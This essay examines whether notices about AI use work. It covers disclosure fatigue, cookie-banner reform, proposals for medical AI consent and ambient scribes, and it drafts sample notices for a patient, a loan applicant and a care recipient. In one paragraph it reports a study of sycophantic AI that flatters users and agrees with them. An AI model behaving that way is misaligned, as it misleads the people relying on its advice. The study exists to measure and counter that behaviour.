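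AI notice laws create a similar incentive. A Texas doctor who fails to mention diagnostic AI risks a large fine, while a hospital that mentions AI to everyone risks very little. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and AI materially influences the care of 50. If it notifies those 50 and, as a precaution, 50 others, a patient who gets a notice has a 50% chance that AI mattered in her case. If it notifies all 1,000, the chance is 5%, the same as before she read the notice. She learns from the first notice that the hospital uses AI, but she learns nothing new from later ones.

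Even so, Proposition 65 seems to have changed products. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes interviews with 32 business leaders, 78% of whom said the law had prompted companies to reformulate. Among manufacturers, 63% said it also led them to change products sold outside California. Business leaders have some reason to describe their industries as responsible, but the researchers had also found that levels of certain chemicals in people's bodies fell nationwide after California listed them. That decline fits the interviews, though it could have other causes.

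A warning that shoppers ignore can still protect them if companies would rather change the product than print the warning. AI notices could protect people this way only if an organisation could avoid the notice by adopting a better practice. A California clinic, for example, can omit the notice if a licensed provider reviews its AI-written messages.

### The case for giving up on disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think these failures are built into mandated disclosure, in which a law makes one party give another a standard set of information before a decision. For this to help anyone, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to supply it, and people have to find, read, understand and use it. If each of those six steps independently worked 80% of the time, all six would work only about 26% of the time.

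*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) argues that a disclosure might be worth reading if it were the only one, but people face too many. In its example, a man who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the sticker on his toaster to the policies of his daughter's soccer league, has no time left for his newspaper. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because each one seems cheap and responds to a story of someone who was harmed. Adding one may also let them avoid passing a more effective law. The book concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

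Simplifying notices doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because the underlying decisions are complicated. A short form leaves out important information, and a complete form in simple words is very long. People also don't necessarily want to decide. Many patients, especially older and sicker ones, would rather leave medical decisions to their doctors.

In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their argument. He compares the accumulation of notices to overgrazing, because each new notice uses up attention that the others need. But he thinks they consider mainly disclosures that try to instruct people, and neglect those that influence people more directly. According to one estimate he cites, Canada's graphic cigarette labels reduced the share of people who smoke by 12% to 20%. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase had 6% fewer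 calories. Customers' knowledge of the calories in their food didn't improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice.

In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the legal scholar Eric Orts adds energy labels, fuel economy figures and company accounts to the list of disclosures that seem to work. He also objects that the book mixes disclosures that governments require with terms that companies write to protect themselves. This weakens some of the most striking evidence, because the website terms that 1 in 1,000 people looked at are largely company terms. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider call nutrition labels relatively successful. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became compulsory, although people who cut down on one fatty food often eat more of another.

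These examples show that disclosure can work, but they offer little support for a bare AI notice. A driver can compare two fuel economy figures before buying a car. A picture of a diseased lung works by discouraging smoking, as intended, but AI notice laws aren't meant to discourage women from having mammograms. "We use AI" gives Maria nothing to compare and shouldn't push her in either direction.

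Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is mainly about standard text that arrives before anything has gone wrong, so it is a weaker objection to explanations of individual results. The lender would write to Tom about his own open loans when he badly wants to know what went wrong, and he could act on the answer. Bubb concludes that regulators should test each disclosure instead of presuming for or against all of them, which seems right.

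### Has anyone measured fatigue with AI notices?

Experiments on AI labels have mostly tested whether a label works at all, and a plain one often does little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users and agrees with them. A basic AI disclosure made no significant difference to any measure of how people saw the system. Labels that warned of flattery slightly reduced trust but had limited effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. Participants presumably already knew they were dealing with AI, so the basic label may have told them nothing new. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that 1,601 Americans were persuaded just as easily by labelled messages as by unlabelled ones.

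People notice AI labels, at least at first. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention to advertisements and found that AI labels drew early glances and pulled attention away from the sales message. This is the opposite of fatigue, but the effect could easily wear off.

None of this shows how people respond after seeing dozens of labels. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed people labels only once and caution that repeated labelling may work differently. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) predicts that the public will stop noticing AI labels, but he bases this on how people treat other repeated warnings. All these labels also concern online content, advertisements or chatbots, not decisions about the person reading them. So far, the idea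 that people will tire of notices like Maria's or Denise's seems to be an inference from other fields.

Researchers could measure it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a method for a related problem, the way professionals get used to an algorithm's advice. It splits the effect after repeated exposure into two parts:

effect after repeated exposure = immediate effect + habituation effect

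The immediate effect of a notice is its effect on someone who has never had one before. Suppose 10% of patients who never get a notice correctly say that AI played a part in their care. Among patients who get their first notice today, 60% say so correctly. Among those who get the same notice today after nine earlier ones, 35% do. The immediate effect is then 50 percentage points and the effect after repetition is 25, so habituation has reduced the effect by 25 points.

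If every patient gets the same notice, patients can't learn from it whether AI affected their own care, however attentively they read it. Patients also can't use a notice to choose care without AI if their hospital doesn't offer it.

### The form at the clinic door

Many patients will probably see their first AI notice at a reception desk. When Maria arrives for her scan, someone hands her a tablet with several pages to sign. They cover billing, insurance, privacy and the use of her records, and somewhere among them is a line stating that the hospital may use AI in her care. There is one box for her signature. If Maria objects to the line, the receptionist can't remove it, so Maria must sign or go without her scan.

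Spector-Bagdady and London call this front-door consent. In legal terms it is a contract of adhesion, which one side writes and the other can only accept or reject as a whole. They describe it as coerced and often unwitting, because patients can't refuse if they want care at that clinic and rarely read what they are accepting.

Maria's case combines almost everything that stops notices from working. The form is long, she signs a similar one at every visit, she has no real choice, and every other patient gets the same line. American hospitals' privacy notices already had these problems two decades ago. In a study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, the notices of major institutions had a median length of six pages, and a median of 80% of people living nearby would have found them difficult to understand.

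Patients can also miss the few real choices they have when a notice mentions AI only in general terms. Spector-Bagdady and London compare a chatbot that screens people for depression before therapy with a warning system, built into the hospital's records, that flags patients at risk of sepsis. A patient could reasonably decline the chatbot and talk to a person, but usually neither she nor her doctor can switch off the sepsis warnings. When a single sentence about AI covers both, a patient who would have refused the chatbot may never realise that she could.

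The form helps the hospital, which can later produce Maria's signature. But that signature would be weak evidence that she knew software would mark her scan.

### Europe tries to get rid of its cookie banners

The EU is now trying to reduce the consent fatigue that its own rules helped cause. It changed its law in 2009 to require consent for most cookies, and cookie banners followed. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission said a solution to "consent fatigue and proliferation of cookies banners" was "long-overdue", as the lawyers Schöttle and Calabro report.

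The Commission wanted websites to make fewer consent requests and to make them easier to answer. Websites would no longer need consent for some low-risk purposes, such as counting visitors, and people could refuse everything else with one click. After a refusal, a site would have to wait six months before asking again. People could also set their preferences once in their browser, and most websites would have to obey them. According to Bruegel, the Commission claimed that half of private websites and 80% of public ones would no longer need banners. Bruegel warned that many browser companies profit from personal data and might make the new settings confusing.

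The browser setting was the only part that would have let people decide once for all sites. The member states removed it from their draft in June 2026 after heavy lobbying, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026). In September, 19 groups asked for its return, according to Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026). The member states' final position of October 21 leaves it out. That position keeps a list of six purposes that need no consent but, as Rijo notes, reduces to four months the time sites must wait after a refusal before asking again.

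Someone who refuses cookies on 50 websites could face up to 100 repeat requests a year under a six-month wait and up to 150 under a four-month wait. With a browser setting, they would face none from sites required to follow it. The member states' version limits how often each site can ask, but people get tired of the total number of requests across all sites.

Removing requests also takes away people's say over whatever lawmakers exempt. Hardly anyone will mind if the exemption is for counting visitors. To reduce AI notices in the same way, lawmakers would have to decide which uses patients, borrowers and claimants don't need to hear about, and Pew's respondents would apparently exempt very few.

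The cookie changes, like the rest of the package, are not yet law (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The web page for *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU's press release announcing the member states' position, still has a cookie banner.

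## What should people be told, when and how?

If a hospital tells every patient about every AI system it runs, patients will probably stop paying attention, so the hospital has to choose which uses to mention. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists have proposed several ways to choose. Hardly any want consent forms for scheduling software, but they disagree about scans like Maria's.

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu of Stanford University published their proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 2025. It covers only tools with human oversight because "use of autonomous AI in health care is rare", as quoted by Stanford Law School. Exceptions have started to appear, such as a pilot Utah announced in January 2026 in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Mello expects physicians to check the agent's work only at first.

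Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sums up the choice as "Ask, tell, or neither?" Asking means seeking consent, and telling means giving notice. The hospital first considers the risk of physical harm, including how risky the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach a patient, and how bad the result could be. It then considers whether patients could act usefully on the information by opting out or changing their behaviour. The case for asking grows stronger as the potential harm from an error increases and as patients can do more about it.

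Patients who get a notice should learn that the hospital uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is. They should also learn why the hospital thinks the tool improves care, how it is monitored and what choice they have. This is a good list, but it describes the tool and not the patient's result, so Maria could read all of it and still not know that the software had marked her spot.

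An invented case that Mello uses to discuss liability also shows why the patient's ability to act matters. A hospital relies on software that checks patients' records every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis. It sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of his other conditions and recent surgery, and he dies. He couldn't have switched the software off, but if someone had told him or his family about it, they could have warned the nurse that his normal readings were odd and asked her to watch him more closely. A notice can be useful without an opt-out, as long as it includes what to watch for.

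Mello, Char and Xu don't want hospitals to disclose every AI tool, because that could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Even where they would require no notice, they want hospitals to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

### Can routine use make silence acceptable?

In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, a Swiss group, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, argue that doctors don't have to mention AI that only supports their decisions. In their view, doctors must get specific consent if AI makes the decision itself, or if the hospital sends patient data to an outside company. They would require specific consent for a system that sets the dose of anaesthetic, but not for software that only measures how deeply a patient is unconscious to inform the anaesthetist.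 They would also require it for a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history, because the patient has to know that it isn't a doctor.

Another of their examples doesn't quite fit the rule. A model predicts from a normal heart recording that the patient will develop atrial fibrillation. The doctor may then prescribe lifelong blood thinners, which increase the risk of bleeding. Shaw and colleagues require consent here because the doctor can't verify the prediction, even though the doctor writes the prescription. Whether a human can check the output seems a better test than whether a human makes the final decision. Maria's radiologist can check the output by looking at the spot, but the official who cut Denise's care couldn't check it because the official saw only a band.

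Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about data comes from data protection law and isn't specific to AI. Maria might hear about the software if it runs on the manufacturer's servers but not if it runs on the hospital's, even though the mark on her scan would be the same. The rule protects her privacy but doesn't help her judge the finding.

Where AI is the accepted medical standard, Shaw and colleagues assume that patients implicitly consent to it, as they do to other technology when they come in for a CT scan. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, compares this kind of reasoning to a burglar telling a homeowner that he is here to stay and the owner had better adapt. Donahue notes that about 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models, but fewer than half of those hospitals check the models for bias. Patients can't have agreed to a risk of worse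 care that they have never heard of, so Donahue wants hospitals to tell them and let them opt out.

Donahue is right about implicit consent. A patient in a CT scanner knows she is being scanned, but she can't see the software that reads the images. Routine use could make silence acceptable only once the public knew about it, as everyone now knows that hospitals keep records on computers. The opt-out is a weaker answer to bias, because most patients wouldn't use it and would still depend on an untested model. Spector-Bagdady and London want the hospital to establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before asking anyone to choose.

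Shaw and colleagues also think doctors may one day have to tell patients when a hospital isn't using AI, if evidence shows AI improves care. A hospital that skipped a proven tool to save money would have more to disclose than one that used it.

### Between telling and asking

Patients may want more than a notice but less than a full discussion of risks. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient advisory councils at a US hospital network. In a survey before the interviews, participants agreed that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care (4.48 out of 5) but were fairly neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). Participants were nearly all white and mostly well educated, so other patients may have different views.

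Stein and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure and consent. For low-risk systems, a general written disclosure is enough, for instance on a website. For medium-risk systems, staff tell the patient and get assent, a simple yes like the one they get before inserting a drip. High-risk systems need informed consent, with a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Medium-risk systems also need it if refusing them would itself be risky, as with a chatbot proven to make psychotherapy more effective.

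It is hard to decide how risky a system is. Stein and colleagues want informed consent if clinicians are very likely to follow the system without enough scrutiny. That could include Maria's software, given how often radiologists in experiments repeated wrong suggestions. But they also allow mere assent for a highly reliable system, even in a dangerous setting. Two hospitals, each grading its own risk, could therefore put the same software at different levels.

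*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* avoids grading risk by requiring acknowledgment whenever AI becomes a meaningful participant in a judgement. These proposals have quite different consequences for Maria:

| Proposal | What triggers disclosure | What Maria would get |
|---|---|---|
| Mello, Char and Xu | Risk of physical harm, and a chance to act on the information | Probably notice, or a request for consent if she could opt out |
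| Shaw and colleagues | AI decides, nobody can check it, or data leave the hospital | Nothing, unless her scan leaves the hospital |
| *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* | AI is a meaningful participant in the judgement | An acknowledgment, but no veto |
| Stein and colleagues | Always, with more at higher risk | Anything from a line on a website to informed consent |
| Donahue | Any systematic use in patient care | Notice and an opt-out |

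The proposals also conflict on whether a doctor who overrules AI should tell the patient. Stein and colleagues think the doctor needn't, because patients expect doctors to weigh conflicting evidence for them. Shaw and colleagues would require a discussion with the patient if AI is generally better at choosing treatments and recommends a much riskier one than the doctors do. That requirement seems right, because a patient deciding whether to accept a harsh chemotherapy would want to know that the more reliable system had recommended it.

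Hospital leaders were still debating in September 2026 whether to tell patients about the use of AI. Bruce (2026), in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*, reports a debate between the chief health information officer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the chief executive of the company K Health, and a cardiologist from the US research agency ARPA-H. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, UC San Diego Health already tells patients when a clinician has used an AI draft to answer their message, partly because the reply may not sound like the clinician. This goes further than California's law, which requires no disclaimer if a licensed provider has reviewed the draft. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, write that hundreds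 of other institutions have adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on disclosure.

Some regulators have set rules without waiting for agreement. In *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to* (2026), Alberta's medical regulator, CPSA, tells physicians that they must inform patients whenever they use AI. But physicians in the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried about the extra work and about overwhelming patients. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. Informing patients is different from asking their permission, since a surgeon can mention the suture without letting the patient choose it. But the comparison is still a fair objection to disclosing everything, because few patients would benefit from hearing about sutures.

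### When AI records the conversation

The case for consent is much stronger when AI records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. This software, often called an ambient scribe, captures what patients say about drugs, sex or their mental health, possibly as audio. Patients lose little by refusing it, because the doctor can write the notes without it. The usual objections to a right to refuse, such as the need for a second set of equipment or the risk of worse care, mostly don't apply.

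The drafts also contain mistakes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error, and another in which an average of 26.3% of key clinical details were missing or wrong across products. Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, and they are supposed to correct the drafts, but an error they miss can mislead every doctor who reads the record later.

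In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) doubt that US informed consent law covers AI scribes, since the software doesn't recommend treatment. Wiretapping laws may still require consent. In *US v. Hollern*, a court convicted a chiropractor whose patients had agreed to be recorded for medical purposes. He had used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment. Consent to a recording therefore doesn't cover every later use of it.

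Gerke and Simon discuss an invented patient, XY, who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. XY doesn't want this recorded and declines on a form that states that refusing won't affect the visit. At the clinic, an assistant remarks that most patients consent. The doctor then says she relies on the software and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and never asks about the drugs.

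The clinic informed XY, offered a choice and eventually got agreement, but XY would have had better care if the doctor had said, "That's fine, I'll type." Gerke and Simon suggest a short video that explains the benefits, the privacy risks and how the hospital addresses those risks, with staff available for questions. Patients should also be able to read their notes and ask for corrections, though the hospital shouldn't make them feel responsible for catching its errors.

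Real consultations have similar problems. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* is based on observations and interviews in primary care. Many doctors struggled to answer questions about who could access the data and what a breach would mean, and some avoided introducing the scribe in certain visits. Patients may also change their minds during a visit, so the study recommends a visible pause control. With that control, XY could have accepted the recording and paused it for the question about mushrooms.

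Patients need time to think about whether to consent before they see the doctor. In a survey described by Physicians Practice (2026), 57% preferred to hear about a note-taking tool face to face and 45% would accept an email. A clinic could do both. TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* adds that the clinic could let patients choose again at each visit. Gilly's figures suggest that some patients will refuse once they learn where the audio goes, and a clinic is only asking for consent if it can accept that refusal.

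### Five ways of telling people

Once an organisation has decided to tell people, it still has to decide how.

| Form | Who benefits most | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | People choosing a provider, and the organisation itself | Very little | People learn nothing about their own case |
| Notice at the time of decision | The person affected | Staff time, and a record of what the AI did | It comes too late, or staff don't know what the AI did |
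| Layered information | People who want details, and their advisers | Writing and updating the details | The fact that matters is behind a link |
| Answer on request | People who already suspect AI | Training and good records | Most people don't think to ask |
| Public register | Lawyers, journalists and researchers | Regular updates | Entries are missing, and none covers individual cases |

A general statement that AI is in use suits AI that works in the background. A participant in Stein and colleagues' study said that "one disclosure is fine per setting". *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* likewise accepts general openness when AI only corrects the grammar of text that a clinician has approved. It calls for individual disclosure for a chatbot, a risk estimate for a particular patient, or an AI-ranked list of treatments.

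A notice at the time of decision is the most useful to the person affected, and the staff time it takes depends on whether it is spoken or written. If a hospital does 100,000 scans a year and staff spend 30 seconds explaining the software to each patient, that takes about 833 hours, nearly half of a full-time job. A sentence in the radiology report takes almost no extra time, but the hospital's systems have to record whether the software marked anything. It would make sense to print the sentence in every report and save the conversation for patients who, like Maria, have a decision to make.

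When to tell patients also depends on what they can do with the information. Maria can keep the software out of the first reading only if she hears about it before her scan. To question the finding or ask for another reading without the marks, she needs to know about the mark before the biopsy. Patients in Stein and colleagues' study wanted to hear about AI well before anything became urgent, which is early enough to keep the software out of the first reading but too early to learn about a mark.

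Layering means putting the most important facts in a short notice and the rest behind a link or in a leaflet. In Mello's list, the tool's function, the clinician's role and the patient's choices belong in the short notice, and the monitoring results can usually go in the link or leaflet. But if the software often raises false alarms in people with scarred lungs, a patient with scarred lungs should see that first. A hospital that gives everyone the same short notice will fail to put such warnings first for the patients who most need them.

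People should at least get honest answers when they ask about AI, but that can't be the main form of disclosure. Pruski points out that patients who dislike AI may not ask about it because they don't imagine it is there, and that doctors may not know what all their software does. Many adults in the Pew survey that Ashoo discusses thought no provider had ever used AI in their care, so they had little reason to ask. Public registers have the same weakness, because people have to think to check them.

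### Notices for Maria, Tom and Denise

Maria's doctor could give her this notice when they discuss the biopsy:

> Software marked a spot on your lung scan. A radiologist examined the scan and judged the spot suspicious. The software can mark harmless spots, and its marks can influence a radiologist's judgement. Before you decide about the biopsy, you can ask us how often spots like yours turn out to be cancer, or ask for another radiologist to read the scan without the marks.

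The notice should keep the words about the radiologist's judgement, though some radiologists would want to delete them. Without them, Maria would probably take the radiologist's agreement as fully independent confirmation, which it may not be. Another reading must also actually be available if she asks for it, and soon enough not to delay treatment if the spot is cancer. Under Shaw and colleagues' rule, the doctor could leave out the whole notice. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* would require only something like the notice's first sentence.

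Tom's lender could put this at the top of its refusal:

> Our computer system refused your application because it scored 585 and we require 600, and no employee reviewed it. The main reason was your number of open loans. Our records show four, but they may be out of date. You can call us if this number is wrong or if you want a person to review the decision.

The medical proposals don't suit Tom well. A refused car loan rarely causes physical harm, so Mello, Char and Xu's first question would count against telling him, even though he could do a lot with the information. Shaw and colleagues' rule would require his consent because the computer decided alone, but consent can't help him correct the old loan. An acknowledgment that AI took part would help only slightly more. He needs the number four, and a notice that gave it would be almost as useful for finding the mistake if it didn't mention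 the computer. The notice should still mention it, so that he knows no person has considered his case yet and that asking for one might change the outcome.

The lender would still have to add its other main reasons and the name of the credit bureau, if it used one. It also can't promise a review it doesn't provide. EU law gives Tom a right to a review, but in most US states the lender could choose whether to offer one.

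Denise's agency could write:

> A computer used your assessment answers to put you in a lower band of need, and an official relied on that band to cut your care from 40 to 28 hours a week. The main change was an answer saying you can get out of bed without help, which may not be true on most days. You can call us to correct an answer. You can also keep your 40 hours until a hearing if you appeal by the date at the top of this letter.

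Shaw and colleagues' distinction between deciding and supporting would wrongly class Denise's algorithm as supporting, because an official signed the letter. Their heart example suggests the opposite, since the official could not check the band without looking at the answers. The notice makes this clear with the words "relied on" to describe how the official used the band. An agency embarrassed by this wording could have its officials read the assessment before they sign.

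Wording like this could soon matter to many people. In an abstract on the same Stanford page as the *JAMA* abstract, Mello and Himaja Nagireddy write that 44 state Medicaid programmes must recheck millions of people's eligibility under new rules by January 2027. Six state agencies have decided to use AI for this, and 21 states are considering it.

Denise would also benefit from a notice before the assessor's visit. If the agency told her that a computer would use her answers to place her in a band, and asked her to describe her usual days as well as the morning of the visit, she might not need to appeal.
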